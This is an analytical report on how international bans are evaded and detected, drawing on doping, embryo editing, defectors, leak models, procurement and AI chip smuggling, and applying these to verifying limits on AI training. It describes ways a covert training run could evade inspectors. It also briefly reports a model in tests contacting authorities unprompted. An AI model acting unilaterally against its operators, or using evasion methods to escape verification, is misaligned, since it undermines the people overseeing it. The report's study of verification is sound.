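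Countries are hard to compare for the same reason. Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025) reports that India again topped WADA's list in 2024, the latest year with figures. India's positive rate was 3.6 percent and China's was 0.2 percent, according to National Herald's *India tops global doping violations list in WADA 2024 testing report*. The gap could reflect more doping in India, better-targeted tests there, or Chinese athletes who are better at avoiding detection. Officials can also distort the figures, as Russian officials did by swapping athletes' samples.

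Trends in positive tests are just as ambiguous. The International Weightlifting Federation (IWF, 2026) reported that positive results fell from 28 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and seven in 2025, although the number of lifters tested rose from 1,078 in 2024 to 1,150 in 2025. Fewer lifters may be doping, or more of those who dope may be escaping detection.

Together, the two kinds of evidence give a rough estimate of the share of dopers that a year of testing catches. The low figure for athletes caught comes from Sagoe and colleagues, who estimate that 0.6–0.7 percent of tested athletes are sanctioned each year. The high figure is about 2.1 percent, which is the 0.80 percent of samples that test positive multiplied by 2.6 samples per athlete. The high figure assumes that the ITA's ratio of samples to athletes holds everywhere, that every positive sample comes from a different athlete, and that all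 of these athletes doped deliberately.

| Assumed doping rate | Basis | Dopers per 1,000 tested athletes | Share caught in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.6% | Birthday survey, Daegu | 436 | 1.5–5% |
| 30% | Birthday survey without the fastest answers, Daegu | 300 | 2–7% |
| 21.2% | Counting survey, Daegu | 212 | 3–10% |
| 18% | Blood doping among endurance athletes, Daegu | 180 | 4–12% |
| 14.1% | Combined studies of competitive athletes | 141 | 5–15% |

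The table applies recent testing figures for many sports to surveys of particular groups, some from 2011, so its estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude. But even under the assumptions most favorable to the tests, about 85 percent of dopers go a year without being caught.

Athletes who keep doping are more likely to be caught eventually. A doper with a 5 percent chance of being caught each year has a 40 percent chance of being caught at least once in ten years, if the risk stays the same and each year is independent. Someone who needs to break a ban only once, such as a scientist who edits one embryo or a developer who needs a single training run, faces much less risk.

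### What one embryo-editing case can show

He Jiankui is the only scientist confirmed to have broken a ban by using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Calculating a rate from his case would require knowing how many other teams could have done the same. A team would need skill in gene editing and a fertility clinic willing to transfer the embryos, and no register lists the teams that have both.

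The table shows what one violation would imply about the violation rate for three assumed numbers of teams. Each interval contains the true rates under which a single violation would not be surprising. The calculation assumes that each team decides independently and that outsiders learn of every violation.

| Capable teams (assumed) | Simple rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.25% to 45% |
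| 100 | 1% | 0.025% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0025% to 0.56% |

With 100 capable teams, the top of the interval is more than 200 times the bottom. The number of teams is also uncertain, which widens the range to between a few in 100,000 and nearly half.

The assumption that outsiders learn of every case is also doubtful. A child born from an edited embryo need not look different from any other, and someone would have to sequence the child's genes and recognize the change to find the edit. He Jiankui wanted scientific recognition and was preparing to publicize his work, but a clinic that edited embryos for paying parents would have good reason to keep quiet. If outsiders learned of only one violation in ten, the interval for 100 teams would run from 0.25 percent to 54 percent.

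An anonymous survey of embryo researchers would not help much, because randomized response works poorly for rare behavior. If 1 percent of 1,203 respondents had broken the ban, the method used in Daegu would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, too wide to distinguish that rate from zero.

### Which AI developers resemble athletes, and which resemble states

A company, university group or private individual with a few hundred AI chips would resemble an athlete or an embryo-editing team, because there could be many such developers and each could act without a government's help. A few hundred chips would be enough for a training run that MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit.

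With many small developers, even a low rate of cheating produces regular violations. If 1 percent of 1,000 small developers broke the limit each year, there would be ten violations a year. Inspectors who caught 5 to 15 percent of violators, the most optimistic range for drug tests, would catch about one of the ten. Sports authorities can accept missing most dopers in a given year because they have more chances to catch them later. An agreement meant to prevent even one dangerous model would need a much higher detection rate, or chip controls that left few small developers able to cheat.

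A government with a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be more like the states that pursued nuclear weapons than like athletes or scientists. There would be few potential violators, each with its own territory, police and secrecy laws, so the nuclear record is a better guide to how often they might cheat. A leading AI company acting alone falls in between. It may have as much computing power as a state project, but its government can search its offices and prosecute its managers. If that government protected the company instead, as Russia protected its athletes, inspectors would in effect be dealing with a state.

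## Defectors, whistleblowers and spies

Insiders supplied the first specific evidence against the Soviet biological weapons program, Russia's doping scheme and Lance Armstrong's cycling team. Outsiders already suspected all three but did not know how the cheating worked or who was involved.

To expose a program, an insider has to understand what the work is for, want to talk, and reach someone outside who can check the story. The Soviet Union made all of this so difficult that a program with tens of thousands of staff ran for about fifteen years before a senior scientist defected.

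### How Biopreparat concealed its purpose

When Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons program in the early 1970s, the Ministry of Defense kept its own laboratories, and a second program developed under the civilian cover of Biopreparat. A military department, the 15th Main Directorate, directed the weapons work in both, according to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006).

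Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, later described it in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), which puts the network at more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Alibek was an army colonel but never wore his uniform, and he carried two internal passports, one identifying him as a civilian. Christopher Davis, a British defense intelligence officer who worked on the case, estimated in a Frontline television interview, *Dr. Christopher Davis*, that Biopreparat had some 50 establishments and tens of thousands of staff, not counting the military's own laboratories.

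Officials explained the work with cover stories they called "legends". They told local residents that an institute did civilian research, and about 15 percent of the work really was civilian. If someone found out that an institute handled dangerous germs, officials said it was developing defenses against biological attack, which also explained the secrecy. Only staff with a special clearance were officially told that they were making weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance.

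More people than that must have guessed what the work was for. Zilinskas writes that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know its ultimate purpose, but Igor Domaradskij, one of the program's leading scientists, thought only a child could have failed to work it out.

Those who did guess had little reason to object. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists that the United States had a secret program too, and many Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the convention. They also had few people to tell, because KGB officers in each institute controlled its documents and communications. Davis found that some of the staff he met in 1991 had never spoken to a Westerner.

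Outsiders could learn little by watching. Biopreparat had its own equipment factories, so it depended less on foreign suppliers. Alibek and Handelman recall that a car with American diplomatic plates once parked opposite the Moscow headquarters, and that its passengers looked at the fence for a few moments and drove away.

### What Pasechnik and Alibek added

By the mid-to-late 1980s, Davis and his colleagues firmly believed that the Soviet Union had a large secret program, partly because of the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. But they knew only its outline, and many academics were skeptical. The skepticism had grown after the US government blamed Soviet-supplied toxins for "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia and several prominent scientists concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings.

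Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in October 1989. British intelligence verified his identity and flew him to England within hours. No Western agency had recruited him, so the breakthrough depended on his decision to defect and on the Soviet authorities letting him travel.

Pasechnik told the British that the program was much larger than they had thought and included strategic weapons, meaning weapons that could decide a whole war. Its scientists were preparing plague and smallpox for use against large populations and trying to engineer germs that antibiotics could not kill. The Irish Times obituary *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* reports that officials treated his account with caution at first because the West knew little about him. British and American experts visited four of the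 sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious.

The public learned of Pasechnik much later. The Spectator named him in January 1993 and noted that the British press had never done so before. Zilinskas incorrectly dates the first public identification to 1994.

Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. By then he had toured American laboratories with a Soviet delegation and concluded that the American program he had believed in did not exist. He could describe the Soviet organization's production plants, stockpiles and war plans because he had helped run all of it, whereas Pasechnik had run one institute.

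Alibek's memoir describes a 1988 meeting about loading anthrax onto SS-18 missiles, which could reach the United States. But he had not mentioned this in his debriefings, and American intelligence analysts do not believe that such a weapon existed. Asylum seekers have a reason to exaggerate, and some invent stories. An Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball" told German intelligence about mobile germ-weapon laboratories, and the United States used his story to argue for invading Iraq in 2003. No such laboratories existed, and he later admitted lying.

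Even truthful defectors can describe only the parts of a program they saw. Zilinskas noted in 2006 that nobody from the Ministry of Defense had spoken truthfully about its side of the program, which he considers the larger and more important part.

The Soviet Union compartmentalized information about its biological weapons program even at the top of the government. According to Soviet documents in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), the Foreign Ministry proposed slightly more openness in January 1990. Its draft went to only 15 people, but two Communist Party officials complained that the deputy minister responsible had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. That May, after Britain and the United States protested privately, the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading summary of the Soviet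 program.

### How doping insiders came forward

The insiders who exposed doping in sport had often taken part in it. Yuliya Stepanova, a Russian 800-meter runner, had doped with her coaches' help. Her husband, Vitaly Stepanov, worked for Russia's anti-doping agency and began sending information to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 2010. WADA then had no power to run its own investigations, and one of its officials eventually referred the couple to Hajo Seppelt, a German television journalist. Stepanova, who had received a two-year ban in 2013, secretly recorded athletes and coaches discussing drugs. Seppelt broadcast the recordings in December 2014, and the couple left Russia.

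That leak led to another. In November 2015 a WADA commission accused Grigory Rodchenkov, the head of Moscow's drug-testing laboratory, of destroying samples. He lost his job, fled to the United States, and in May 2016 told *The New York Times* how officials had swapped urine samples at the Sochi Olympics. Russian intelligence officers had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and laboratory staff passed samples to them at night through a hole in the wall.

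Rodchenkov had helped run the scheme, so WADA hired Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to check his story. McLaren's experts found scratches inside the caps of stored bottles. Some samples contained more salt than a healthy person's urine can, which supported Rodchenkov's claim that he had added salt to make clean urine resemble the original. In his second report, in December 2016, McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had taken part in the cover-up or benefited from it. In 2018, however, the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the punishments of 28 Russian athletes because the evidence against each of them was insufficient.

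Armstrong's US Postal Service team had no security service to protect it. Emma O'Reilly, a former team masseuse, gave journalists a detailed account of its doping for a book published in 2004. Armstrong attacked her publicly and in court, and most of his teammates stayed silent.

That changed after 2010, when Armstrong's former teammate Floyd Landis emailed cycling officials about the team's doping. Landis had already lost his Tour de France title for doping and was struggling to find a place on a top team, so he had less to lose. Federal investigators then questioned other riders, who risked prosecution if they lied, and the US Anti-Doping Agency offered shorter bans to those who cooperated. By October 2012 the agency had testimony from 26 people, including 11 of Armstrong's former teammates. Landis later received $1.1 million under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the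 US government.

The agency traced the scheme back to 1998, so outsiders had a specific and correct account of it after about six years. But it took another eight years to strip Armstrong of his titles.

### Two nuclear insiders

Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was an informant for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for several years. The CIA moved him to the United States in January 1988, after his wife and children had left Taiwan. American officials used his information to confront Taiwan's government, which depended on the United States for its defense. Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor that year and ended its nuclear weapons work. Taiwan had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Baker's list of seven violators leaves it out.

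Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's Dimona plant from 1976 to 1985. He had access to the underground building where Israel extracted plutonium for weapons, and he secretly took about 60 photographs. He gave them to *The Sunday Times* in London, which asked nuclear weapons experts to question him before it published his story in October 1986. The experts concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had thought. Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome and abducted him before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison.

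Vanunu's disclosure came almost three decades after construction began at Dimona and did not change Israel's policy. American intelligence had long believed that Israel had the bomb, and the United States had stopped pressing it to disarm. Chang's information had more effect because it reached a government that was willing and able to stop the project.

### A simple model of leaks

Suppose that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year. With N such people over t years, the expected number of leaks is p × N × t. If people act independently, then:

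chance of at least one leak = 1 − exp(−p × N × t)

Here exp(−x) is the chance that something expected to happen x times on average does not happen at all.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes 2016) estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of leaking by the time it came out, and calculated the smallest p that would make this true.

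| Secret | People (Grimes's estimate) | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance program PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee experiment, which withheld syphilis treatment from Black men | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

The lowest estimate corresponds to about one leak per 245,000 person-years, and the highest to about one per 4,100. All three estimates depend heavily on how many people are counted as knowing the secret. For PRISM, Grimes counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency, although far fewer employees knew about the program, so his estimate of p is too low.

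Estimating p from exposed secrets alone makes it too high. In a hypothetical set of 100 secrets, each is known to 1,000 people. Over ten years, insiders expose 20 of them after an average of five years, and the other 80 stay hidden. A researcher who knew only about the exposed secrets would count 20 leaks in 100,000 person-years. The true rate is 20 leaks in 900,000 person-years, one-ninth as high.

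Grimes acknowledges this bias but expects his high staff numbers to outweigh it. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that Grimes does not make his case and that at least some types of conspiracy do not tend to fail. Nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so the data cannot show how large the bias is.

The next table applies Grimes's lowest and highest estimates to the Soviet program and to a hidden AI training run. The Soviet rows assume a staff of 30,000. If the same share of staff had full clearance across the program as at Vector, about 200 people officially knew its purpose.

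| Project | People × years | Chance of a leak, lowest p | Chance of a leak, highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet program, if all staff knew | 30,000 × 15 | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| Soviet program, if only cleared staff knew | 200 × 15 | 1.2% | 52% |
| Hidden training run, with preparations | 300 × 1 | 0.1% | 7% |
| Hidden training run, mostly automated | 30 × 1 | 0.01% | 0.7% |

Grimes's own formula would give 82 percent instead of 84, because it limits the expected number of leaks to one a year.

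Fifteen years of secrecy was long but not astonishing if every Biopreparat employee understood the work, and the secret could easily have lasted longer if only 200 did. The model predicts that 300 people would probably keep a training run secret for a year under either of Grimes's estimates.

That prediction depends heavily on p, as the cycling team shows. If about 30 people knew of the doping and the first detailed account came after six years, the rate was one leak in 180 person-years, more than 20 times Grimes's highest estimate. At that rate, a group of 300 would have an 81 percent chance of a leak within a year. The cycling estimate has the same bias, since other teams of the period also doped and many of their secrets lasted longer. But cyclists, who could change teams and talk to reporters, plausibly leaked more readily than Soviet scientists under KGB supervision.

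*Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members have little to lose and much to gain by defecting. These incentives can also change suddenly, as they did for Armstrong's teammates once investigators had Landis's account. Leaks therefore tend to come in clusters, which the model doesn't capture because it treats each person's decision as independent.

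### Who would know about a secret training run

The technical reports on OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 (2024) each credit roughly 200 to 300 people. Not all of them were essential, and a covert project that copied known methods could manage with fewer, but it would also need people to install chips, supply power and guard the site. The table's figure of 300 people is therefore a reasonable guess for a large run. A run on 100 chips in a shipping container might need only about a dozen.

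Whether staff would recognize a violation depends on the rule. Biopreparat's staff could believe they were working on vaccines because the Biological Weapons Convention permits vaccine research. A breach of a computation limit is harder to hide from engineers, who can calculate the total themselves. But managers could tell the engineers that inspectors had approved the run, and tell technicians that the chips were answering users' queries.

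AI researchers have been more willing to speak than Soviet weapons scientists were. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity. The company backed down after press coverage. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that month and publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

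These people worked at publicly known companies and could leave for other jobs. A government running a covert project could select loyal staff, restrict their travel and imprison them for talking. A ban would also change who does the work. Scher (2026) speculates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. The researchers who carried on would probably be the least likely to report the project.

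Intelligence agencies could look for covert projects without waiting for an insider to come forward. Scher suggests that they monitor high-risk researchers and look for suspicious hiring or chip rentals. Since so few people have the right skills, an agency might notice if many of them stopped publishing or changed jobs at once. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

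### Whistleblower laws, rewards and asylum

Most American whistleblower laws for private-sector employees protect people who report illegal acts, but many dangerous uses of AI are legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reviews the proposals to fill this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law forbids it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill and extended them to contractors. As of August 2026, Congress had passed neither proposal.

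California's existing law, SB 53, sets a higher bar. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects safety warnings only if they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online channel for anonymous reports of violations of the EU's AI Act.

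If large training runs were banned, an employee who reported a secret one would be reporting a crime, which existing whistleblower laws are more likely to cover. These laws would help most against a company that hid a run from its own government.

They would do much less against a government that was itself cheating. An American who told Chinese inspectors about a classified US project could face prosecution for espionage, and a Chinese engineer who told American inspectors would risk at least as much. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on whistleblowers to help find hidden chips and prohibited research, so it would need a way to protect such people.

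Scher places whistleblowers first among eight ways to find covert AI projects and proposes secure, anonymous channels for them. He also suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A state that broke a treaty might never pay a fine, so the treaty's members would probably have to fund the rewards themselves.

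His third proposal is asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Past cases support including families. Alibek fled with his, and the CIA did not move Chang until his wife and children were out of Taiwan. But asylum and large rewards would also attract people who invent stories, as Curveball did. Inspectors would need details they could check, such as the address of a data center, chip serial numbers or records of the training run. Computer files are easy to copy but also easy to forge, so a location they could visit would be more valuable than a document alone.

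Scher also proposes that high-risk organizations regularly submit statements from several employees in different divisions, perhaps five or more, that no prohibited research is under way. To hide such research, each signatory would have to lie rather than just stay silent, and each could expose the others. This would work only at organizations that inspectors already knew about.

### When AI systems do the research

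Scher expects AI systems to carry out a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time an international agreement takes effect. A project that once needed 300 people might then need 30, which in the model would cut the chance of a leak by about 90 percent. The remaining staff could also be the most trusted.

The AI systems could in principle report the project themselves. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert authorities or journalists to apparent fraud. But the operators of a secret project would control the systems' training and network access, so they could remove this behavior or block the messages.

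Automation would help inspectors at sites they already knew about. Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people, so inspectors could examine more of the work. At a hidden site, they would have no such access, and automation would leave fewer people who could reveal it. But people would still have to obtain the chips and connect the power, and they might notice an unexplained data center even if they knew nothing about the model inside it.

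## Purchases of equipment and supplies

Purchase records helped expose Iraq's biological weapons program, and a seized cargo helped end Libya's nuclear one. By then, both countries had been buying equipment and supplies for years. AI chips should be easier to track than most of what they bought, because very few companies can make them. Even so, prosecutors say smugglers have moved thousands of restricted chips into China.

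Purchases can reveal a secret project if it needs something scarce that few suppliers sell, the order looks wrong for the buyer's stated purpose, and someone notices. Baker includes procurement monitoring among the methods that can reveal nuclear sites a state has not declared. Suspicious orders are often hard to notice because the supplier holds the invoice, customs officers hold the shipping papers, and inspectors in another country may be the only people who know what the buyer declared.

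### The Khan network and Libya

A.Q. Khan, a metallurgist who ran Pakistan's enrichment laboratory, secretly bought European equipment for Pakistan's bomb. He and his suppliers later sold the same technology to other countries. Their main product was the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium.

Libya first discussed centrifuges with Khan in 1984 but decided the project was too demanding, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. After getting two samples of a more advanced model in 2000, it ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000.

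A plant of that size needs about a million parts, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*. The network split the work among companies in many countries (the IAEA lists 13), so most suppliers saw only a fraction of it.

Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) described one of these suppliers, a factory with about 30 permanent staff. It made 14 types of part from 300 tonnes of aluminum. Khan's associate Buhary Tahir presented the order as oil and gas equipment. A Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, took back the drawings as each part was finished and erased the computer copies, saying he was protecting trade secrets. The police said the aluminum was not export-controlled. However, an invoice in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* includes tubes of a stronger alloy that is on a nuclear-related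 control list.

The factory sent its parts to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. In October 2003, with German and Italian consent, the United States and Britain had the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. Officials there removed five containers listed in the paperwork as "used machine parts". The quantities in the Malaysian police report add up to about 25,000 parts, including 2,208 casings. If each centrifuge needed one casing, the casings were enough for about a fifth of Libya's order.

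*Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) credits the discovery of the shipment to American and British spies, who had penetrated the network over several years. The paperwork did not reveal it. Malaysian police showed photographs of the parts to the country's nuclear experts, who could not confirm that the parts came from a centrifuge, so a customs officer who opened the crates without a tip-off would probably have let them through.

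The seizure strengthened negotiations that had already begun. Libya had approached Britain in March 2003 about its weapons programs but resisted outside checks. A few days after the seizure, a British intelligence officer confronted Libyan officials with the evidence, and they agreed to a visit by American and British experts that month. Libya publicly renounced its weapons on December 19. Tobey also describes Libya's other motives, including the need for foreign investment in its oil industry.

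The CIA had been watching Khan since the late 1990s, but Libya still received documents on nuclear weapon design from his network in late 2001 or early 2002. George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, later argued that acting on the first clue would have removed only part of the network and let it regrow.

A Reuters story in Business Recorder reports that the authorities who stopped the ship missed one shipment of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. But the seizure led investigators to more of the network. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that it led to a raid in Johannesburg, where a company had built a system for operating 1,000 centrifuges. Libya never received the rotating parts for its advanced centrifuges, so it could not have run them.

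### Iraq's growth medium and Hussein Kamel

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created the UN Special Commission to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq told the commission's inspectors that its military biological work had consisted of ten people doing basic research.

The inspectors doubted this partly because of Iraq's purchases of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. In December 1994 they asked several governments for sales records. The news agency JTA reports that Israel supplied documents on ten tons of growth medium from a British company. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (April 1995) includes the inspectors' comparison of Iraq's imports with its hospitals' needs.

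| | Hospital use | Iraq's special imports in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Under 200 kg a year | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Packaging | 0.1–1 kg | 25–100 kg |
| Types | Many | A few, not including the most commonly used |

At the hospitals' rate of 200 kg a year, the 1988 imports would have lasted 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four to five years, in which time hospitals could have used at most about 1,000 kg, less than 3 percent of the total.

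Iraq called the order a one-time mistake, but its health ministry had kept buying small packages for hospitals throughout the period, and inspectors found evidence of more large-package purchases in 1989 and 1990. They located 22 tons of the 1988 imports. Iraq said rioters had destroyed the other 17 tons in hospitals after the war, and offered documents that it later admitted it had "recreated".

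People often credit the defection of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of Iraq's weapons programs, with exposing the biological program. In fact, UN officials had disclosed the suspicious imports that February, as Wright (1995) reported in the *Los Angeles Times*. The inspectors' second *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), from October, gives the sequence that followed:

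- **July 1:** Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them in weapons.
- **August 7:** Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan.
- **August 17:** Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, and blamed Kamel for hiding this.
- **August 20:** Inspectors took possession of a large collection of documents.

Iraq now declared that it had made at least 19,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 liters of concentrated anthrax. The purchase records had helped to force Iraq to admit production in July, though its hope of getting sanctions lifted also influenced that admission. The records could not show what Iraq had done with the toxin and anthrax. The government disclosed that only after Kamel left, largely because it expected him to reveal it.

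The Iraqi case is the clearest success in detection through purchase records. But the inspectors had unusual powers, which Iraq accepted after losing a war, and they made their comparison about seven years after the main imports.

### Syria's barite

Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a common mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the purpose listed in the shipping documents was acid filtration, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). The Syrian agency stopped the remaining deliveries after Israel destroyed the suspected reactor in 2007.

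The IAEA concluded only that it could not rule out a nuclear use for the barite. The contradiction was supporting evidence once investigators had a suspicious building to connect it with, but barite has too many ordinary uses for the purchase alone to have revealed the reactor.

### When purchases reveal little

A state that makes its own equipment, as the Soviet Union did for its biological program, leaves few purchase records abroad. Iraq was less self-sufficient, but it already had nine large fermenters from a state veterinary laboratory when it could not get an export license for a 5,000-liter one, and it later used six more at a vaccine plant. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) reported that Iraqi scientists also researched homemade growth medium after sanctions began in 1990.

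Purchases of ordinary goods in ordinary quantities are also uninformative. Embryo editing uses supplies that thousands of laboratories buy for permitted research, so the purchases of a team that wanted to break the ban would hardly stand out.

Buyers can also conceal their purchases by using other companies or false papers. Iraq named the wrong site on the certificate for one imported fermenter. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) reports that some of Libya's uranium compounds arrived in bottles labeled as other chemicals. An inspector can catch such lies by visiting the stated destination, but only if the supplier or its government shares the paperwork.

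### Who makes AI chips

Few industrial products have a supply chain as concentrated as that of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The specialized memory for the chips comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

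*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for hidden data centers, partly because training can be distributed across multiple sites.

A suspicious chip order is harder to recognize than Iraq's order for growth medium. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, and a cloud company that orders 10,000 looks like many other customers. The chips also pass through server makers, distributors and resellers, who may know little about the final user.

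### How many chips smugglers have diverted

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four American prosecutions since 2025 that involve similar methods, including shell companies and false paperwork.

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports that included 400 Nvidia A100s, an older chip. The defendants allegedly bought the chips through a company that claimed to deal in real estate. A month later, prosecutors in Texas announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious brand.

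A larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, but not the company itself. The prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that the defendants put thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse to fool auditors.

Taiwan brought its own case in August. Prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing B300s, a newer Nvidia chip, and called an Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The United States had by then relaxed some of its limits on chip sales to China (Dent, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, 2026), but the B300 servers were still restricted.

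On December 8, 2026, the US Department of Justice announced charges against three people in an expanded case (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). A newly unsealed indictment accuses a Chinese electronics executive of diverting servers with Nvidia chips on behalf of Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, according to AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). When questions about Megaspeed arose in 2025, Nvidia said it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips.

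Prosecutions show only the smuggling that investigators found, so the total is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

The table converts these quantities into H100-equivalents and applies the computing rate from MIRI's draft treaty. It assumes that an H100-equivalent costs about $31,000, that each B300 server has eight chips, and that one B300 equals about 2.3 H100s. It counts an A100 as roughly one-sixth of an H100 and every chip in the national estimate as one H100.

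| Diverted chips | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida case, 400 A100s | 63 | 6 months | 500 years |
| Taiwan case, 130 servers | 2,400 | 5 days | 13 years |
| Texas case, $160 million | 5,000 | 2 days | 6 years |
| Super Micro case, $510 million | 16,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| Central estimate for 2024 | 140,000 | 2 hours | 12 weeks |

Each of these cases would have supplied enough chips to exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within about six months, but not enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in the most permissive drafts, within a year. The 2024 total would have been enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, but only if one project had collected chips that probably went to many different buyers.

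These figures come from a trade that China had not agreed to stop. A treaty would oblige its government to help enforce the limits, which could reduce smuggling by private companies. If the government itself were cheating, smugglers would still have the advantage that foreign investigators cannot follow the chips into China.

### Did smuggled chips train Chinese models?

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with the export limits then in force. The main run took less than two months and used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A few thousand chips were therefore enough to train one of the leading models of late 2024.

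In June 2025, an American official accused DeepSeek of using shell companies to get around export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That December, the news site *The Information* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell series. According to its sources, intermediaries installed the chips in data centers outside China, dismantled the servers after inspection, and shipped them to China in pieces. Nvidia said that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centers and thought the story far-fetched, but that it would pursue any tip.

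An American official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say publicly how the government knew. Without chip records or other proof, these accusations remain suspicions. They also show that it is hard to tell from a finished model which chips were used to train it.

### Registering chips and checking where they are

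A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onward, and inspectors could use it to decide what to count. They would also need to confirm that the hardware works and that its identity matches the record, because a count alone would not expose dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case.

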